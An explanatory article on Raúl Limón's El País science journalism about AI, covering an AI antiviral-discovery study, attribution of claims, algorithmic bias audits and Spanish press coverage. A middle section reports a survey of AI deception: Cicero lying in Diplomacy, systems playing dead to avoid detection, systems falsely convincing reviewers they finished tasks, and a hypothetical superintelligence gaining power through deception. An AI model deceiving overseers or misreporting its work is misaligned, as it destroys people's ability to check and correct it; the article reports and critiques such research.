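# Raúl Limón's reporting on artificial intelligence for El País

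## Who is Raúl Limón, and does the journalist state personal views on AI?

Raúl Limón covers science and technology for El País, a Madrid daily newspaper. Limón's subjects include artificial intelligence, quantum computing, space, energy, medicine and wildlife. Some of the AI articles describe researchers who use AI to look for new drugs, and others describe how AI systems fail or might do harm. In May 2026 Limón won a Spanish prize for science communication with one of the articles on drug discovery.

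A few terms recur in this kind of coverage. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to process and produce language. Algorithmic bias is a systematic error in an automated system that disadvantages some groups.

Several El País journalists interview AI researchers, so a reader has to check the byline to know who wrote a particular article.

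### A general science reporter

The 2026 prize notices identify Limón only by employer, with no mention of a degree, earlier jobs or books. The website of the CILAC Forum, a science forum for Latin America and the Caribbean linked to UNESCO's office in Montevideo, keeps an archive of headlines and short summaries under Limón's name. The English version dates articles from March 2023 "Sea 2023", presumably because a translation program misread *mar*, the Spanish abbreviation for March, as the Spanish word for sea. The same program probably produced the English headlines, in which case their exact wording is not Limón's.

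Twenty of the dated entries run from August 2022 to March 2023, and six of those are about quantum physics and quantum computing. The more recent batch, listed under "Raul Limon" without the accent, also covers the Spanish company PLD Space and its Miura 1 rocket, a shortage of battery materials, and a University of Seville plan to connect a fusion reactor to the grid within ten years. Limón also interviews the oncologist Núria Malats about pancreatic cancer and the chemist Luis Liz Marzán about noble-metal "nanostars" that pick up signals from cells. One article concerns an architect's proposal for a relative of pi, named psi and equal to 3.140923.

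The older articles under Limón's name are just as varied. They cover a laser that diverts lightning, data centres in orbit, the next generation of wifi, the hardships of young red kites and the Ig Nobel prizes for odd research. One is parliamentary reporting on an amendment to Spain's science law about temporary contracts.

None of the twenty headlines and summaries mentions artificial intelligence. On 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Limón's two entries were about a quantum simulation of a wormhole and the new official prefixes for very large and very small quantities. Two of a later group of ten summaries on the CILAC site mention AI, one about recreating extinct molecules and the other about digital rights experts who want closer monitoring of algorithms. The same ten also cover restored contact with a space probe, the spread of damage through ecosystems, fossil traces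 on the Huelva coast and a botanical laboratory in the Guadalquivir valley. These thirty entries are only part of a longer archive, so the proportions are weak evidence. They are consistent with a general science reporter who took up AI as it became news, and they do not suggest a specialist or a campaigner.

### The prize and the antiviral study

Limón won the print and online media category of the biotechnology communication awards given by AseBio (2026), the association of Spanish biotechnology companies. He received 1,500 euros, and the awards were presented at the Ateneo de Madrid on 21 May. The winning article appeared in El País on 28 May 2025, under a headline that translates as "Artificial intelligence detects antivirals ten times faster and from limited data". AseBio said it chose the article for showing AI's potential to speed up the search for antiviral treatments and for explaining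 complex advances to the general public rigorously and clearly.

AseBio represents 350 companies, universities and other bodies with an interest in good press for biotechnology, so its praise for an article about a promising biotechnology result carries somewhat less weight. The makeup of the jury partly eases that concern. According to AseBio's April list of finalists (2026), the four members came from a society of biotechnology communicators, the Science Media Centre at Spain's public foundation for science and technology, a federation of biotechnologists and an association of women researchers. They chose from more than 35 entries across all categories, in what AseBio called an especially close vote. The other finalist in Limón's category was Teresa Guerrero Fernández of El Mundo, with an article on a "Noah's ark" of animal cells in Barcelona. The jury also gave an honorary prize to Patricia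 Fernández de Lis, chief editor for science and technology at El País and director of Materia, its science section.

AseBio did not name the research that Limón's article described, but the headline and date fit a University of Pennsylvania study of enterovirus 71, which causes most cases of hand, foot and mouth disease. The infection usually causes a mild rash and fever, but it can lead to severe neurological complications, especially in young children and in adults with weak immune systems. US regulators have not approved any antiviral drug for it.

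Machine-learning models usually need many examples, but the laboratory had test results for only 36 small molecules. In *Antiviral discovery using sparse datasets*, Cesaro, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on those 36 to learn which molecular shapes and chemical features tend to go with blocking the virus. They then applied the model to a Chinese list of cosmetic materials and chose eight compounds that it predicted would work. Five of them slowed the virus in cell experiments. Finally, the team simulated the movements of the molecules on a computer. According to the laboratory summary by Cesaro and colleagues, the compounds in the simulations stuck to certain spots on the virus, which could help later researchers stop it changing shape and entering cells.

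Five out of eight is a hit rate of 62.5%. Penn Medicine's *New AI technique can uncover antiviral compounds using limited data* (2025) puts this at about ten times the usual rate for traditional screening, which implies a usual rate of around 6%. With only eight compounds, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 91%, by the standard exact calculation. Even the bottom of that range is well above 6%, so the advantage is unlikely to be luck alone. However, the 6% is for screening in general, and eight compounds drawn at random from the same cosmetics list would have been a better comparison. Compounds that slow a virus in a dish are also only leads, and still far from being medicines.

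If this is the study behind the article, "ten times faster" in the headline is not quite what the researchers found, which was a hit rate ten times higher. César de la Fuente, who leads the Pennsylvania laboratory, made a separate remark about speed when he told Penn Medicine that the method was collapsing months of trial and error into days. Read charitably, the headline is plausible, because a laboratory with ten times the hit rate needs about a tenth as many tests to find each working compound, and fewer tests usually take less time. But nobody timed two searches against each other, although a reader of the headline would suppose that somebody had.

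The consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble collaborated on the study and supported it, which may explain the interest in cosmetic ingredients. De la Fuente co-founded one biotechnology company and advises several others. A reader would want to know about these commercial ties when a source describes the method as "especially powerful", though such ties don't make the result wrong.

Limón had written about the same laboratory almost two years earlier. CILAC's *The scientist who 'resurrected' Neanderthal molecules to find new antibiotics* (2023) reproduces the opening of an article from 25 August 2023. The byline there is missing the author's name, but a matching summary appears in the archive under Limón's name. De la Fuente's group uses AI to search for molecules that might kill antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and it looks in places where chemists would not ordinarily start, such as wasp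 venom and the full set of human proteins. The group then extended the search to Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct kinds of human, to recreate molecules that *Homo sapiens* lost during evolution.

Limón's opening paragraph is more definite about the danger than de la Fuente (2024) is. It cites a World Health Organization warning about microbes that "will kill 10 million people around the world each year". *¿Cómo puede ayudar la inteligencia artificial a combatir la resistencia*, de la Fuente's article in a Spanish magazine, gives an estimate that resistant bacteria could cause up to ten million deaths a year by 2050. The English text of Limón's paragraph omits the year, "could" and "up to". Perhaps some of these were lost in translation.

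In both articles, AI is a laboratory tool for deciding which molecules are worth an expensive test. The articles balance Limón's reporting on AI's dangers and chatbots' mistakes, which alone would give a lopsided idea of the journalist. However, two articles about one laboratory are weak evidence that Limón is enthusiastic about AI in science generally.

### Telling the reporter from the source

A newspaper interview includes the words of at least two people, and readers often attribute the source's statements to the reporter. An interview from 2 March 2023 shows how to tell them apart. It is about quantum computing, so it is easier to read without taking sides.

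Limón interviewed Sergio Boixo, a Spanish physicist at Google Quantum AI. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which even slight disturbances can corrupt. Engineers try to protect the information in one "logical" qubit by spreading it over many physical ones, so that the machine can detect and repair errors. The week before the interview, Limón had reported that Google had made progress with this technique. Google described the result as the first experimental demonstration of scaling up a logical qubit and said the practical benefits would come "someday".

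Boixo made a bolder forecast. In the Limón archive, the interview's headline gives Boixo's name followed by the quotation "We are very close to having an error-free quantum computer", and the summary says Boixo "believes" such computing will arrive in two or three years. The quotation marks and the verb both attribute the forecast to Boixo. Limón asked for it and reported it, and may have chosen it for the headline, though at many newspapers an editor does that.

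Boixo's forecast now looks too optimistic. In December 2024, when Google presented its Willow chip, the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore quoted a scientist who said that the team had passed the threshold of error correction but did not yet have an error-tolerant computer. The team hoped to reach the next step, a logical qubit good enough to build with, in "2-3 years' time". So 21 months after the interview, a smaller goal was as far off as the whole machine had been in Boixo's forecast. This would count against Limón only if Limón had made the prediction or presented it as settled.

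The summary also makes claims that it doesn't attribute to Boixo. It describes his team as the one "that has opened the way" to robust quantum computing, without giving a source. The summary of the previous week's article calls Google's method "a critical step", also without attribution. A headline from 17 February 2023 is blunter: "Quantum computing threatens internet security". It has no quotation marks and names no expert, and is accompanied only by a summary about an experiment with a rudimentary ten-qubit machine. In sentences like these, the newspaper itself makes the claim, and it is fair to hold both the newspaper and the reporter who signed the article responsible for it.

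The same test works on the AI articles. In the summary about monitoring algorithms, digital rights experts "demand" action. The article on Neanderthal molecules opens with a quotation from the geneticist Edith Heard, who predicts that people will be dying of resistant infections in 10 or 20 years. The headline of the prize-winning article, however, states in the newspaper's own voice that AI finds antivirals ten times faster, so the newspaper is responsible if the statement is imprecise. Even so, this is a claim about a piece of research, not an opinion about whether AI is good or dangerous.

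Limón's documented work on AI consists of reporting. It includes no signed column, talk or interview in which Limón estimates the existential risk from AI or takes a position on how governments should regulate it, though such a piece may exist elsewhere. Limón's choice of subjects is weak evidence of personal views, because reporters cover what is new and what editors ask for, and a reporter who interviews both worried and excited researchers may agree with either, or with neither. If a researcher told Limón in an interview that AI could end humanity, it would therefore be wrong to write "Limón warns that AI could end humanity." An accurate citation would name the researcher and say that the remark was made to Limón.

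## What has Limón reported about the dangers and errors of AI systems?

Very little of El País's coverage of the dangers and errors of AI can be attributed to Limón with certainty. Of the thirty entries described above, only one concerns harm from AI, and the CILAC archive reproduces just a one-sentence summary of it. In that entry, digital rights experts worry that algorithms could violate human rights, but the summary doesn't identify the experts or the rights.

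The entry has no date, but the dated entries under Limon run from newest to oldest. If this list does too, the article came out before Limón's report on restored contact with a space probe. That probe is probably Voyager 2, whose signal NASA recovered in early August 2023. So Limón was probably writing about the harms of algorithms within about eight months of ChatGPT's release.

None of the thirty entries is about extinction, loss of control, deception by AI or chatbot errors, but the sample is too small to show that Limón avoided those subjects.

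El País has covered some of these subjects, but copies of its articles on other websites often lack the byline. One copy of El País' *Melanie Mitchell*, a 2024 interview with the American AI researcher, marks the questions with a "Q" and doesn't name the interviewer, so it isn't enough evidence to credit the interview to Limón. The same caution applies to the newspaper's interviews with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists known for their warnings about losing control of AI.

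### Deception and loss of control

The English copy of *Why it is so dangerous for AI to learn how to lie*, published by El País on 14 May 2024, also has no author's name, so it may or may not be Limón's work. The article is about a survey in the journal *Patterns* of known cases in which AI systems misled people. Most of the quotations come from Peter S. Park, one of the survey's lead authors and then a postdoctoral researcher in existential AI security at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

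In one case, a poker program with bad cards makes the biggest bet and scares off the other players. In another, a program negotiating for a product hides its interest to get a lower price. Other systems played dead to avoid detection, or convinced human reviewers that they had done a task when they hadn't. According to the article, the systems are not aware of what they are doing; they look for the best way to reach an objective, and sometimes the best way is to mislead somebody.

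Park's main example is Cicero, a system that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate and are free to lie. Meta announced in 2022 that Cicero had beaten human players. Its employees had noticed that Cicero made worse moves when it lied, so they programmed it to be more honest. Park and colleagues then tested Cicero's honesty and concluded that Meta's claim, published in *Science*, was false.

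Park draws three points from this: Meta succeeded in training an AI to pursue political power, though only in a game; it tried and failed to make the same AI honest; and outside scientists had to correct the record long afterwards. The last point is mostly about Meta, since companies can also misjudge products that have nothing to do with AI. But it matters for safety because it means a developer's sincere report that a system is honest isn't enough.

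Park also argues that companies are racing to build a superintelligent AI, a system that doesn't exist yet and would surpass humans in most capabilities of economic and strategic importance. Such a system could carry out long-term plans and use deception to gain power, for example by giving politicians false information or financing disinformation. Park's biggest fear is that it would build a growing coalition of human allies and use them to take power, in pursuit of a goal that people would discover only afterwards.

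Cicero shows that a system can deceive when deception helps it win a game whose rules allow lying, but it doesn't show that a more capable system would seek power outside a game. To support that claim, Park compares AI with rich people, who have often used deception to become more powerful. The comparison makes it plausible that deception is useful to anyone who wants power, but doesn't establish whether an AI would want it. One could reply that an AI might seek power because it is useful for almost any goal, but that claim needs its own argument, which the article doesn't include.

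In the article, Michael Rovatsos, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, was not convinced that an ability to deceive creates a risk of losing control, as long as developers design their systems with appropriate rigour. In his view, the real problem was that developers weren't doing this and were releasing systems without such safety checks. He also called the survey's discussion of long-term effects "highly speculative".

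The two researchers agree more than this suggests, since both thought that companies were releasing systems without enough care. They disagree about whether care would be enough, and much of that disagreement depends on whether a safety check can catch a system that deceives. The cases in the survey count against Rovatsos's view, because a system that plays dead to avoid detection has already defeated one kind of check. Researchers did discover those deceptions, but it is hard to know how many better ones there might be.

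Park told El País that nobody could reliably train large language models not to deceive. Park said some engineers took the problem very seriously, others expected to reach honest AI by trial and error, and others refused to accept that the risk existed. Trial and error is reasonable when engineers can see the errors, but it is much less reassuring with deception because engineers can mistake a successful deception for honesty. The methods have improved since 2024, but they are still imperfect in late 2026, and Park's statement remains broadly right.

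The headline is less careful than the article. It contains the quotation "It will deceive us like the rich", but those words do not appear in the English text. The nearest passage is Park's remark that a superintelligent AI "like the rich, would be expert in carrying out long-term plans" to seek power deceptively. Park was describing what a certain kind of future system would be able to do, but the headline presents this as a prediction about what AI will do. Translation may account for some of the difference, but the article's text is a more reliable source for quoting Park.

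### An objection to the focus on existential risk

A year earlier, El País had published an opinion article on a related dispute. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest language model. One reason for the request was the risk of losing control of civilisation.

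Nuria Oliver, a Spanish computer scientist with a doctorate from MIT's Media Lab, responded on 3 May 2023 that the proposed pause was questionable, and she objected to the focus on existential risk. *La pausa en la inteligencia artificial* (2023), published in a Spanish journal of primary care paediatrics, reviews the article for readers well outside computer science.

Someone can make this objection without believing that the existential risk is zero. Regulators and researchers have limited time, and some harms from AI already have victims, so it can be a mistake to concentrate on a harm that may never happen. The usual answer is that extinction would be an enormous and irreversible loss, so even a small chance of it is worth a lot of work now.

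How much this disagreement matters in practice depends on whether the two kinds of work compete. A six-month pause would take a lot of political effort, and someone who cares mainly about present harms could reasonably prefer to put that effort elsewhere. But a good safety check before release might catch both systems that deceive their testers and systems that misinform their users.

### When a chatbot should say that it doesn't know

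Misinformed users were already a practical problem in 2024. In their survey, Park and colleagues include sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user. They argue that sycophantic answers are more harmful than ordinary mistakes because people are less likely to check an agreeable answer, so the false belief lasts longer.

Language models also produce hallucinations, false statements that they present as fact. In September 2024, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues at the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV), working with the University of Cambridge and a Valencian research network, published a study in *Nature* on a closely related problem. There is no sign that Limón covered it, but the study helps explain what researchers meant when they told journalists that chatbots were unreliable.

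The team compared successive models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and BigScience's BLOOM. Euronews (2024) reported that they asked each model thousands of questions on mathematics, science and geography, and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant answer is one that gives no definite response, such as "I don't know."

Newer models were more accurate on difficult problems but less likely to respond that they couldn't answer. According to UPV (2024), reliability had worsened in some respects between GPT-3 and GPT-4, a trend the university called "alarming".

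A model can become more accurate and less reliable at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model gets 40 out of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and avoids the other 40. Its successor answers all 100, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. The successor gives 50% more correct answers but twice as many wrong ones, and the share of answers that are wrong rises from one third to two fifths.

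In this example the successor gives 20 more correct answers and 20 more wrong ones, so it is an improvement only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good. That may well be true for someone who wants ideas for a birthday party, but it is unlikely for someone who asks about the dose of a medicine. Refusing to answer also has a drawback, because a model that refused every question would be useless even though it would never be wrong.

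Hernández-Orallo was also worried about where the errors occur. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release on the study, he explains that models can solve certain complex tasks and still fail at simple ones in the same field. People don't expect this, because a person who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always add. Someone who has watched a chatbot solve a hard problem will therefore tend to trust it with an easy one. Users then check the answers that look difficult and miss the mistakes in the easy ones.

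An outside researcher told Science Media Centre Spain that the paper was very interesting and agreed that the trend could undermine users' confidence. The researcher wanted developers to build models that recognise their own limits and refuse questions they can't handle.

The newer models did better on hard problems, although the phrase "increasingly unreliable" in the press release's headline is easy to misread as meaning that they knew less or got fewer answers right. GPT-4 was among the most recent models in the comparison and is several generations old in late 2026, so the study doesn't show how often a current chatbot guesses when it should admit that it doesn't know.

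## What has Limón reported about bias, ethics and rules for AI?

Limón's only known article on the ethics of AI is the one on monitoring algorithms. According to its one-sentence CILAC summary, digital rights experts want somebody to start monitoring algorithms and improving them "preventively", before they violate human rights, because AI is advancing.

The word "start" suggests that the experts thought little monitoring was going on, and "improve" suggests they wanted repairs more than bans. Human rights cover more than bias. For example, an algorithm that reads private messages could violate everybody's privacy equally. Bias is a common reason for demands like this one, but saying that Limón's article was about it would be a guess.

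The article probably appeared between late March and early August 2023, judging by its place among the entries under Limón. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act, which sets duties according to the risk a system poses, but the EU didn't adopt it until 2024. So the experts were asking for checks when Europe had no general law on AI.

### Checking an algorithm before it does harm

Authorities usually wait for a complaint before investigating discrimination, such as from someone a bank has refused a loan. This works badly with algorithms because people often don't know that an algorithm made the decision. It also takes many cases to see that a system refuses one group more often than another, and by then it may have decided thousands of applications.

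In a preventive check, somebody tests the system on realistic cases before anyone relies on it, compares the results for different groups, and has the developers correct any problems. The checks must continue after launch because a system that was fair to last year's applicants may not be fair to this year's.

In *Hacia una gobernanza algorítmica transparente*, Bustelo Gracia argues for systematic bias audits, particularly of algorithms that governments use to make decisions. Governments are a sensible place to begin because people who are dissatisfied with a tax office, unlike a bank's customers, can't switch to another. It is unclear from the summary who would carry out the audits. The developer knows the system best but has a reason not to find much bias. An outside auditor is more independent but needs access to the data and often depends on the developer for its fee. A public authority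 can demand access if the law allows it, but it needs staff who understand the system.

Telos, a magazine published by the foundation of the telecommunications company Telefónica, describes two ways that bias gets into an algorithm. The training data may reflect past discrimination, or the designers may have chosen poor criteria for the algorithm to optimise. One of its examples is a British system for assigning university entrance grades, which the authorities withdrew because it systematically penalised students from schools with fewer resources.

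After the pandemic cancelled exams in 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to rank their pupils and then fitted that ranking to a spread of grades based largely on the school's earlier results. If nobody at a school had got the top grade in chemistry for three years, its best chemistry pupil in 2020 would have struggled to get one, however good, because the model allotted the school few or no top grades. An equally good pupil at a school with a long record of top grades would probably have got one.

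Very small classes had too few pupils for the statistics to work, so Ofqual relied on teachers' predictions, which tended to be generous. Small classes were more common in private schools. The model could therefore favour richer pupils without any information about their parents' income.

Ofqual withdrew the grades four days after pupils received them and let pupils use their teachers' assessments instead. Some had already lost university places. Ofqual had checked for bias beforehand, and on results day it reported no evidence that the process had introduced any. But the choice of what to measure limited what the check could find. It mainly compared how groups of pupils did in 2020 with how similar groups did in earlier years, and a model built to reproduce earlier results will tend to pass that test. Group averages also hide what happens to an excellent pupil at a weak school.

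That choice can be hard even for an honest auditor. Telos also mentions reports from Spain of algorithms that led to bank accounts being wrongly closed and to arbitrary decisions about prisoners' risk of reoffending. In an invented example, a prison tool assesses two groups of 100 prisoners; 50 people in the first group will reoffend, and 20 in the second. The tool labels 50 people in the first group as high risk and is right about 40 of them. In the second group, it labels 20 as high risk and is right about 16.

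In both groups, a high-risk label is correct 80% of the time, and the tool flags 80% of those who will reoffend. But among people who will not reoffend, it wrongly labels 10 out of 50 (20%) as high-risk in the first group and 4 out of 80 (5%) in the second. A prisoner in the first group who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to get a label that could delay release.

If two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool can't be equal on all three measures while it still raises some false alarms. Better programming can reduce mistakes without removing this conflict. Somebody must decide which kind of equality matters most, and statistics alone can't settle that. The prisoners, the prison service and the company that sells the tool might all give different answers.

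### Who covers AI regulation at El País

Limón is not known to have interviewed a Spanish researcher about AI ethics or bias. The interviews with Boixo, Malats and Liz Marzán were about their own scientific work. No article about the AI Act or AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI, can be traced to Limón.

This doesn't show that Limón was uninterested. The known CILAC entries end in September 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, and Limón did write about legislation in the article on Spain's science law listed under "Limon". If there are later articles by Limón on the AI Act, their dates will matter, because the Act's duties take effect in stages and legislators can change the timetable. An old article is not a safe guide to which duties apply in December 2026.

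Other journalists at El País were also covering the subject. The CILAC archive credits Manuel González Pascual with an interview of 22 April 2023 with Gabriela Ramos, a senior UNESCO official who had promoted an international declaration on the ethics of algorithms. Ramos said the question was how to regulate AI, not whether to. She thought technology, like medicines, should have to meet quality standards before companies can sell it.

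Patients can't judge a drug's safety by looking at it, and a bad drug can hurt many people before anyone notices. The same is true of an algorithm that scores loan applications. But a drug has a fixed composition and a stated use, so trial results stay informative for years. A chatbot has thousands of uses and its developer may change it every few weeks, so a test from January may reveal little about the version in use in June.

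Drug regulators partly address this by continuing to collect reports of side effects after they approve a drug. So the comparison supports continued monitoring as well as a test before sale.

Ramos's standard still appears stricter than the one in Limón's article. Under hers, a system that fails a test before sale stays off the market, whereas the digital rights experts, at least in the summary, asked only for monitoring and improvement. Someone could reasonably support their proposal and reject hers, because large companies can afford long tests more easily than small ones, and because delays also harm people if the new system would have made fairer decisions than the officials it replaces. But monitoring without any power to stop a release gives a company little reason to fix an expensive problem. Which proposal is better probably depends on the system, because the case for a compulsory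 test is much stronger for a tool that helps decide who stays in prison than for one that recommends films.

González Pascual had also reported, on 28 March 2023, that three members of Spain's AI Advisory Council had left in protest at a scientific collaboration agreement between Spain and the United Arab Emirates. No bias audit could resolve this ethical dispute, because they objected to the agreement, not to how an algorithm treated different groups.

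The division of work was not strict. González Pascual also wrote about a DeepMind program that learned to play the board game Stratego, a subject that would have suited Limón equally well. Freelances such as Pablo Jiménez Arandia contribute too. According to a profile on the website of Climate Arena, a 2024 conference, he writes for El País among other outlets and has investigated how governments and companies use algorithms. He did some of those investigations with partners, including Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the government of Catalonia.

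### Whose opinions reach Spanish newspapers

If fairness depends partly on a choice between values, it matters whose values the public hears about. González-Arias and López-García (2024) examined this in *El tecnopesimismo en la prensa escrita española en el debate público*, published in the journal *Austral Comunicación*. They collected 912 articles containing "IA", the Spanish abbreviation for AI, that twelve Spanish newspapers published between 23 April and 23 May 2023. Six of the newspapers began in print and six online.

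The researchers ran the articles through software that used OpenAI's technology to label passages by subject, which produced 12,405 labels on 9,408 passages. They kept the 67 labels that contained a form of the word "ethical" and checked the 327 passages with those labels by hand. After adding some passages and splitting others, they had 344. They sorted these by topic and speaker, counting both the journalists who signed the articles and the people they quoted.

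González-Arias and López-García concluded that the prevailing view of technology was pessimistic. They found that large technology companies led the discussion, while politicians, governments and civil society took little part. They found no systematic differences between individual newspapers, but did find some between the older newspapers and the online ones.

The two most common topics were the destruction of humanity and the need for ethical standards, at 11.5% each. Malicious use came next at 10.1%. Regulation accounted for 7.7%, democratic governance for 5.9% and the possible benefits of AI for 5.6%. Surprisingly, none of the fourteen topics is called bias or discrimination, even though the researchers cite an earlier study of about 30,000 British and American articles in which the two main worries were biased algorithms and the future autonomy of AI.

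Spanish newspapers may have neglected bias that month, or the method may have missed some of their coverage. The software may not label any passage "ethical" in an article about a bank that wrongly closes customers' accounts, even if the article describes the injustice in detail. Some passages about bias may also have been counted under another heading, such as ethical standards. The researchers acknowledge that they can't be certain they captured the whole ethical debate, but they think the sample represents it adequately.

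The month was also unusual. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, left Google at the start of May and warned of its dangers, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, testified to the US Senate on 16 May. Both events would have put people from technology companies in the news, and Hinton's warning would have added to the articles about catastrophe. González Pascual's interview with Ramos, who came from outside the industry, appeared one day before the sample began. The finding is good evidence about those four weeks but weaker evidence about Spanish journalism in general.

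It is even weaker evidence about El País, which supplied 36 of the 912 articles and 15 of the 344 passages. That is about four passages for every ten articles, close to the average for all twelve newspapers. Limón's article on monitoring algorithms could be among the 36, since its likely publication dates include the whole month, but there is no evidence that it is.

The sources for three of Limón's articles on AI are roughly known. One relied mainly on the digital rights experts, while another, and very probably the prize-winning article, was about César de la Fuente's university laboratory. None of the three centred on a technology company, which differs from what González-Arias and López-García found. But the two laboratory articles are about drug discovery and would hardly have counted as ethical debate, so only one article can be compared with those findings. Limón's choice of sources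 also seems to depend on the subject. When he covered quantum computing news from Google, he interviewed a Google physicist.

Even in the one comparable article, it is unclear who the "digital rights experts" were. The phrase suggests civil society, and they may well have been academics or campaigners, but they could also have been consultants who sell audits of algorithms. Such consultants might be right that governments and companies need more audits, but readers should know if the people recommending audits also sell them.
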